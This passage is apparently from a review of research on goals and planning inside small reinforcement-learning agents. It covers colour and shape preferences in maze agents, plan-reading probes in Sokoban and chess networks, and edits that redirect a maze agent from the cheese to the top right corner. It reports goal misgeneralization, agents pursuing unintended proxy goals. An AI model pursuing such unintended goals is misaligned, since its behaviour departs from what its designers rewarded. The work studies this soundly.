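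Ramanauskas and Şimşek then looked for rarer effects. They trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three channels, and gave each agent 11 different choices between objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines used a single channel. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.

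If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, someone who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need to train more than 1,500 to have a 95% chance. The researchers found their outliers by searching through many measurements, so some may be less remarkable than they look. They dismiss one agent's slightly circular preferences as a statistical accident. But they tested each choice 1,000 times, so there is little doubt that the strong preferences are real.

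### When shape matters more than colour

Brown and Young came to the opposite conclusion, finding that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour did. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (a cross, a plus sign, a diamond or a ring). An agent trained on red crosses, for instance, received a reward of 1 for reaching the cross and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. When tested with other objects, agents tended to favour those that shared a feature with their training goal.

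Whether an agent relied more on colour or shape depended on the object it was trained on. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a slight preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour. The maze walls were also black, so colour was a poor way to find a black object, and agents trained on one relied on its shape. A different selection of shapes and colours could therefore have changed which feature had more influence overall.

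Several other differences may help to explain the clash with the yellow gem:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could see | Objects of a few pixels, often invisible | Visible shapes in a 5-by-5 maze | Visible shapes, 16 by 16 pixels each |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Mainly yellow, red or white lines | Twelve combinations of colour and shape |
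| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per goal |

Visibility matters, because an agent cannot learn to recognise a shape that shrinks to one or two pixels. It is not the only factor, since most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the yellow gem over a clearly visible red line. The mixture of colours matters too. Yellow uses both the red and green channels, while red, blue and green in Brown and Young's mazes each used a single channel. Brown and Young also used a simpler network than the other two studies. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

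Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. They cite earlier work on image classifiers, including *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which looked for the "shape bias" that leads young children to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape. But training also affects this bias, so a convolutional network doesn't always favour shape. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that simple networks develop the bias from relatively few examples when the labels they learn are based on shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent that learned eight words for shapes and eight for colours developed a bias towards colour instead.

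### Early goals that persist

Brown and Young mainly wanted to know what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then another. They first trained 12 agents, each on a single goal with a different combination of colour and shape. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second goal, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 in all. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained an object that brought no reward, bringing the total to 298.

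The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. They fitted scores to the agents' choices, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, not counting near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, because no agent had ever had to choose between two rewarded objects.

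The first goal often survived the second stage of training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. This makes sense because the second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent lost no reward by still preferring them. As with the coin at the end of the level, training never tested the old goal, so it put no pressure on the agent to drop it.

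Training on one goal could also limit what an agent learned about a later one. When an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, it came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little need to learn about the shape. This is similar to what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

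The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less likely to pursue crosses if the cross was part of their second goal than if it was part of their first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features. They also found that agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects, although most agents ignored most objects.

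### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. In their method, latent policy gradients, a list of ten numbers, w, stands in for everything the agent has learned to value. Another list, φ, describes an object by marking its colour and shape with ones and everything else with zeros. The object's predicted value is

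v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The chance that the agent goes for an object is proportional to eᵛ, with a value of 0 for reaching nothing. If only one object is present, the agent therefore reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

The method simulates training by adjusting w in small steps that would increase the reward. Without a limit, the value of the goal would rise for ever, so the model includes a setting τ that stops it at 1/τ. If the list is w₀ before a stage of training and φ describes the goal, the list afterwards is approximately

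w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The expression 1/τ − φ · Sw₀ is the amount by which the goal's value is still too low. The rest of the formula closes this gap with the smallest possible change to w. This change is a projection, meaning that it moves w to the nearest point on a flat surface where the goal has the required value. Training on several goals in turn amounts to a series of projections.

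A small example shows how this produces the effects Brown and Young observed. Their fitted value of τ was 0.698, so training raises a goal's value to about 1.43. For simplicity, suppose all values start at zero and training on one feature does not affect any other. The formula then divides each shortfall between the goal's colour and shape according to their strengths, which were about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds.

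An agent trained on red crosses gets 1.43 × 4.5 / 13.4, or 0.48, for red and 0.95 for crosses. If it trains on red diamonds first, red gets 0.81 and diamonds get 0.63. A red cross is then already worth 0.81 when the second stage begins, so the shortfall is only 0.63, of which red gets 0.21 and crosses get 0.42. The table compares the results, along with those for the opposite order:

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
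|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

When training moves from red diamonds to red crosses, diamonds keep their value, red gains value, and crosses gain less than half as much as they would have without the earlier training. This can reverse the agent's preference between a red ring and a blue cross. The model predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses will choose the cross 50% of the time and the ring 31% of the time, while an agent trained on red diamonds first will choose the cross 29% of the time and the ring 52% of the time. In both cases, it predicts that the agent will reach neither object the remaining 19% of the time.

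The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. The model predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the pairs with a clear preference. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77% and 72% on the same two measures. The full model also made useful predictions about agents trained in two stages when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

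A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, scoring 87% on the first measure. Order can matter greatly for particular pairs of goals, as in the table, but it explained little of the overall variation between agents. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

The experiments used only one type of network, one learning algorithm (PPO) and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Each agent was also trained with a single random seed, which is a serious limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents developed different preferences after identical training. The behaviour of the individual agents used as examples might not recur if they were retrained. Averages over many agents are more reliable, but the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis started as copies of only 12 others, so one unusual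 seed in the first stage could affect eight of them.

The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. It therefore cannot represent an agent that seeks red crosses but not other crosses or other red objects. Brown and Young added separate values for combinations of features to a version of the model in which training on one feature did not otherwise affect another. This predicted the agents' choices better than the same version without combinations, but not as well as the full model. Some agents may therefore have learned to seek particular combinations.

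## Plans found inside game-playing networks

Brown and Young's model predicted an agent's choices from its training history, without using anything in its network. Such predictions can't show whether an agent represents a place or state it hasn't reached yet. To find out, other researchers have examined networks that play Sokoban and chess, two games that are hard to play well without thinking ahead. They found information about future moves in both kinds of network, and changing that information often changed what the network did next.

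### Probes and interventions

A linear probe gives each possible answer a score. If h is a list of activations from the network and p is the list of weights the probe learned for one answer, the score is p · h, the sum of each activation times its weight. The probe's output is the answer with the highest score. Researchers train the probe on recorded activations after the network has finished training, without changing the network's weights.

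Suppose a network stores two activations for each square of a board, and the probe's weights for the answer "a box on this square will go up" are (1, 2). If the activations are (3, −1), the score is 3 − 2 = 1. To raise the score to some value α with the smallest possible change, an experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h + [(α − p · h) / ‖p‖²] p

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights, here 5. If α is 6, this adds one copy of p, so the activations become (4, 1) and the score becomes 4 + 2 = 6. The experimenter then lets the network continue and sees whether the box goes up.

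The intervention is necessary because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. For example, two activations, A and B, might always rise together before an upward push, although only A affects the agent's moves. A probe that put all its weight on B would predict every push correctly, but overwriting B would not change the agent's moves.

Both methods need controls. A probe might compute the answer from a description of the board, so researchers compare it with a probe that is given only the raw observation, or with one trained on the activations of an untrained network. A large change to the activations in any direction might disrupt the network, so they also test random changes of a similar size.

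### A network that benefits from time to think

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull, so one push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on this game with an actor-critic method. The training was model-free: the network had no built-in model of the game and no procedure for searching through possible moves. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small penalty for each step.

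The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 main activations for every square and updates them mostly from that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through the layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of unseen test levels. Guez and colleagues then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which raised their success rate by about 5%. This suggests that the network used the extra steps to work on a solution. But Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so they did not establish what the network was computing.

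### Reading a route and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the activations inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". A probe's only input was the 32 activations that one layer stored for that square.

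The probes trained on the network's memory did far better than those trained on the board itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the board probes a lot but the memory probes very little. This suggests that the network stores what will happen on a square at that square's position in its memory.

When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. On one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way, but soon changed to a longer route that worked.

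The researchers selected these examples, some from levels they had designed for the purpose, so the pictures don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan. A measurement over 1,000 episodes is stronger evidence. It showed that while agents stood still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of their later actions.

To test whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Agents normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares along it, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk further and 200 in which it had to push a box further:

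| Layer changed | Longer walk | Longer walk, random weights | Longer push | Longer push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between sets of random weights. The contrast was clearest for box pushes in layer 3, where the probe's weights succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones. Writing "never" on the short route might have worked by making the route look blocked rather than by directly editing a plan. Even so, the agent's route depended on what the network stored about squares the agent had not yet reached.

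### A harder test

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and tried to redirect single moves in ordinary difficult levels. They scored each probe's predictions with a measure called F1, which is 100 for a perfect probe, and counted how often an intervention changed the agent's behaviour as intended:

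| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but using it to change the activations had almost no effect, so a probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own. The probe for box directions was the most accurate and by far the most effective, so the network's plan seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

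Many of the failed interventions called for pushes that would have trapped a box. The researchers therefore also counted how often they could make a box go in at least one of the three alternative directions without trapping it. By this measure, interventions on box directions succeeded 82.5% of the time.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The same study found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, which is unexpected because each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that this "pacing" gives the network more time to work out its plan.

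The penalty for a few extra steps is small compared with the benefit of avoiding a mistake. Ignoring discounting, an agent that solves a level in 30 steps scores 10 + 4 − 3 = 11. An agent that places three boxes, traps the fourth and continues to the 120-step limit scores 3 − 12 = −9. Walking one step away and back loses 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point.

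Several experiments support this explanation. The plan that the probe read had an F1 score of 51 when the agent began to circle, compared with 68 at the same step in other episodes. The score rose faster than usual during the circle. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with pauses of the same length, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% of levels.

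Pacing is one of the better-tested instrumental strategies in a simple agent. It earns no reward itself, and it mostly disappeared when the agent got time to think in another way. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing greedy mistakes. Without it, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in levels that it solved when given time to think. That push earned a reward of 1 but could make the level impossible to finish.

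### How the network builds a route

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of how the network makes its plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 activations for every square on the board. A channel is one of these activations taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. The researchers identified 59 of them as path channels, which store future movements. A high value for a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right.

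The researchers tested this classification by erasing what the channels had stored from previous steps. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

Changing the path channels directly also controlled the agent's own movements better than the earlier probes had, with a success rate of 53.2% instead of 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave some weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

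The network extends its routes with kernels, small tables of weights that combine the values on neighbouring squares. Some kernels copy a "right" value one square to the right, extending a route forwards from a box. Others copy it one square to the left, extending a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels let a route turn a corner.

A small board shows how these parts work together. This is an idealised version, with one channel for each direction and walls all around the edge:

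| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Floor | Wall | Wall |
| 2 | Floor | Box | Floor | Wall |
| 3 | Floor | Floor | Wall | Floor |
| 4 | Floor | Floor | Floor | Target |

The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. The network starts routes at the box in both directions, and another at c4, from which a push to the right would reach the target. Each route grows by one square per round:

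| Round | Going right from the box | Going down from the box | Going back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b2 | b2 | c4 |
| 2 | b2, c2 | b2, b3 | c4, b4 |
| 3 | Reaches the wall at d2 | Joins the route from the target at b4 | Joins the route from the box |
| 4 | c2 cancelled | Complete | Complete |
| 5 | b2 cancelled | Complete | Complete |

By round 3, the "down" values on b2 and b3 and the "right" values on b4 and c4 form a complete solution. The wall at d2 has a negative value in the "right" channel. The kernels that extend routes backwards also carry this negative value back, so it cancels the route to the right one square at a time. Another route starts at d3, because a downward push from there would also reach the target, but it runs into the same wall and disappears in the same way.

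The channels for different directions also suppress one another, so the stronger "down" value on b2 helps eliminate the "right" value. When two routes are equally good, this suppression lets the network settle on one.

To test the role of negative values, the researchers made them positive when a route was about to disappear. This kept the neighbouring part of the route in place 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones. In one example, the resulting plan went through a wall.

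They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained with different random seeds, so the method was not an accident of one training run. But the network's design suits this method unusually well, because its memory is laid out like the board and it repeats the same local computation many times. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without this repeating design, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The account of the original network is also incomplete. For example, it leaves out how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

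### Looking ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network evaluates a position in a single pass and still plays well enough for a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

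The researchers wanted positions in which simple rules of thumb would probably fail. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. These studies count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

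To test this, the researchers changed each position slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the changed version into the original. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

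The first move's destination and the altered square also had large effects, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle had an effect of only 0.55 on average, which would lower the same probability from 50% to 37%.

They also found part of the route this information takes to the decision. Transformers use components called attention heads to move information from one position to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting a single link from the third move's destination to the first move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5.

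Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that identified the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The 92% figure comes from difficult puzzles with one clear solution, all of which Leela had solved, so it does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is only the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. Accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh, though still better than on a random network.

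Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network considers both lines, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

The chess results are weaker evidence than the Sokoban results of what reward alone can produce. Leela's network learned from games in which an earlier network, combined with a search procedure, had chosen the moves. It was trained to predict the share of the search's visits that each move received, which encouraged it to reproduce the results of explicit look-ahead in a single pass. The Sokoban network had no search results to imitate.

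### Solutions that the network doesn't play

A network can also compute a good plan and fail to follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the full network played something else. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The future squares still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

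About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the later layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they changed the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

In a broader set of puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. It may therefore have helped partly by making Leela more aggressive in general, which is an advantage in puzzles that often reward sacrifices. When the researchers ran the search that generates the training target, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the target did not cause the mistakes. As in CoinRun, training would have favoured the right behaviour in these positions, but the network relied on a tendency that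 had worked elsewhere.

### Encoded targets that don't persist

On the small Sokoban board, b4 is a sub-goal in the sense of an encoded target. The box must reach that square before it can turn towards the target, and the network stores the turn in advance. The interventions show that such information steers the agent. Kobayashi and colleagues also found encoded sub-goals, but their networks had learned to predict the actions of agents that were already pursuing those sub-goals. The Sokoban network learned from reward. It received a reward for each box on a target, but none for moving a box to a square like b4.

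There is no evidence that the network treats such squares as goals in themselves, and it drops them as sub-goals when they are no longer useful. After each push, the new observation removes that push from the stored plan. Once the agent in the 2024 study was no longer forced to follow a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which a wall appears during a level and the network finds another route.

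In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the path channels to a value function because targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones, and the network picks the stronger route. On this account, a square on the route gets its value from its connection to a target, much as the key in the corridor gets its value from the chest.

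The comparison with a value function is imperfect because the stored values do not fall as a route gets longer, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network normally chooses short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers showed this by giving it two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

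The network's preference for short routes is largely a by-product of how it constructs them, although an observer who saw only ordinary games might conclude that it had a goal of minimising pushes. These experiments also do not show what the network would pursue if pushing boxes onto targets stopped earning reward, because doing so always earned reward in training. Studies of the maze agent that learned to seek a corner instead of the cheese are better suited to that question, because that agent's goal already differed from what earned it reward.

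## Goals found inside trained agents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of several maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese placed in top right regions of different sizes. For this network, which has 3.5 million parameters, the region was the top right 5 by 5 squares. In new mazes, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues wanted to know whether the network stores a target that an experimenter could find and change.

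### When the agent goes for the cheese

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They recorded the agent in 5,239 mazes that had such a square and had the cheese outside the training region. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict from three distances whether the agent would reach the cheese:

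| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was shorter. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving out either of the other two made little difference, partly because they are strongly correlated with each other.

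If an agent's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, its behavior would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. The straight-line distance slightly improved the predictions even when the regression included the number of steps, so Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weak. When they repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the straight-line distance had no weight in three and the opposite effect in one, whereas the other two distances had the same effect in all 13.

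### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found 11 in which high values appeared at the cheese's location and moved when the cheese moved.

To test these channels, they replaced the activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the agent's preferred move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze. Even if the channels work as proposed, the second figure should be below 100%, because the new location often lies in the same direction from the decision square, and then the move should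 stay the same.

A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

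As expected, the location of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even when the location stayed the same, replacing these channels affected behaviour more than replacing random ones. These channels may also carry other information, or the researchers may have noticed them because they have a large effect on behaviour in general.

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a square they had chosen. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The intervention worked less well for squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner, and sometimes failed altogether.

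They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the agent's step probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete it without a stray move 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

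### Two goals, or cheese on a map?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that become active in different contexts. It pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and the layout of the maze helps to predict which. The researchers could also influence each tendency separately. They computed a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations with the agent at its starting square, then subtracting the activations recorded with the cheese removed from the maze. Subtracting this vector from the activations throughout an episode made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a similar vector for the corner by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze, and adding it drew the agent towards the corner. Applying both changes together produced both effects.

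However, adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it seek the corner less. If each vector controlled the strength of a desire, we would expect adding it to strengthen that desire and subtracting it to weaken it.

A simpler explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it hides the cheese. This is exactly true at the starting square, because h − (h − h₀) = h₀. Elsewhere in the maze the activations differ, but the agent still usually behaved as though the cheese were gone. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first, whereas a general loss of interest in cheese would not depend on where the cheese was.

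The same doubt applies to channel 55. It may be part of the network's map of the maze, showing where the cheese is, which would be just as useful to an agent that avoided cheese. *Understanding RL Vision* earlier identified features in a CoinRun agent that detect objects and influence its value estimates and policy, but an agent can detect an object without having it as a goal.

A 2023 forum post, *High-level interpretability*, reports probes on several of the maze networks. In the later layers, the cheese's location was easier to read from a cheese-seeking network than from a corner-seeking or an untrained one. The probes read the location of an irrelevant red gem about as well from the cheese-seeking network as from an untrained one. The cheese-seeking network therefore seems to preserve information about the object that matters to its behaviour. But according to the post, the method can't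 distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese". It also can't detect the corner goal, because all the networks contained information about the corner's location.

### The corner as a step towards the cheese

The agent might also have a single routine with two stages, going first to the corner and then to the cheese. In training, heading for the corner always brought it close to the cheese, so the corner could be a sub-goal. Trim and Grayston (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* by putting the agent in the top right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. If it had such a routine, the agent should then have headed for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%.

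This result comes from a single maze and rules out only one version of the idea. Since the cheese was never far from the corner in training, the agent could have learned to go to the corner and look for cheese nearby. That routine would have earned full reward in training but would leave the agent with nothing useful to do in Trim and Grayston's maze. It is hard to say whether this routine differs from having two goals, because nobody has found channels that store the corner as a target.

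The agent does at least seem to seek the corner rather than just move up. In another maze, where it could go up or step left, closer to the corner, it went left with 96% probability.

### Where the wrong turn appears

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a later study of the network Mini and colleagues used, examined activations closer to the output. The author made two mazes that differed by one wall, so the path to the cheese went up in the first and right in the second. The activations of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer summed to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second.

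When the cheese was in the training region, a total above 30 meant the agent almost certainly had to go up to reach it. When the cheese was elsewhere, high totals often pointed to the corner instead. When the total was high at a decision square, the agent still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese.

The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The change turned failure into success in 15.7% of the mazes and success into failure in 3.5%, so the channel was causing some of the failures.

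The author suggests that many components each push toward a particular move and that the final layers add up these pushes. This resembles a collection of triggered responses. But any maze network, even one with a single stored target, must turn its information into moves somewhere near the output. The experiment shows that the wrong direction is already present in the last convolutional layer, but not why the network computed it.

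### Trying to change goals in a crafting game

The maze has few possible sub-goals because the agent only has to walk somewhere, but Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, has many. An agent in Craftax earns rewards for achievements that build on one another. For instance, it needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The 2025 post *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained on this game with PPO for a billion steps.

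The author trained linear probes to predict four things from the agent's activations:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square it would interact with

The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. An agent's surroundings and inventory often make its next step obvious. The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, but the probe results don't establish this. If the observation already reveals the answer, a probe will succeed whether or not the network has computed a goal.

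The interventions are more informative. Adding the probes' weights to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. This could still be a failure of the probes, because Taufeeque and colleagues controlled a Sokoban agent's movements much better by changing the right channels directly than by using probes.

Changing the network's weights succeeded in giving the agent new goals. The author continued training copies of the agent on 12 altered reward schemes, such as rewarding them only for killing cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water, while discouraging large changes to the weights. The author then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy. Copying the weights for two goals at once usually produced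 an agent that pursued both.

The author describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes". On this account, the new weights strengthen reactions the agent already had, such as mining coal when it sees some, and the agent has no general planner that could be given a new goal. However, the author calls the results inconclusive because the changed weights might instead evaluate how well each action serves a particular goal. In either case, the copied values came from training on the new reward. The experiment shows that a small change can give the agent a new preference, but not that the original agent stored its goal in those weights.

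### Represented goals or triggered responses

Mini and colleagues describe what they found as goal representations, while the Craftax post favours an explanation based on learned responses to particular situations. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers should expect to find a goal inside an agent. A mouse may search successfully for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, in which case its surroundings partly determine its goal. Different networks may also pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, given a network's raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying the task that network had learned.

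That result shows that it can be hard to read a network's purpose from its weights. It doesn't contradict the maze findings, which came from the activations of one network and included interventions. But as Rajcic and Søgaard argue more broadly, an agent can reliably reach something without representing it as a goal.

The dispute is easier to test if one separates where the objects are from which object the agent is pursuing. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model controlling a robot arm encodes which object the instruction names, where each object appears, and where the arm should move at three different sites. The robot needs to keep track of the requested object because its instructions vary. The maze agent did not need to store its target separately, since only one object was worth reaching throughout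 training.

If an agent stores its choice of target, a single fixed edit should send it to a different object wherever that object is. The edit should work throughout the maze and with activations of ordinary size. If the agent has only triggered responses, edits should work by making the agent act as if it saw something, or by strengthening and weakening responses it has already learned. They should also work less well where the object would normally attract the agent less.

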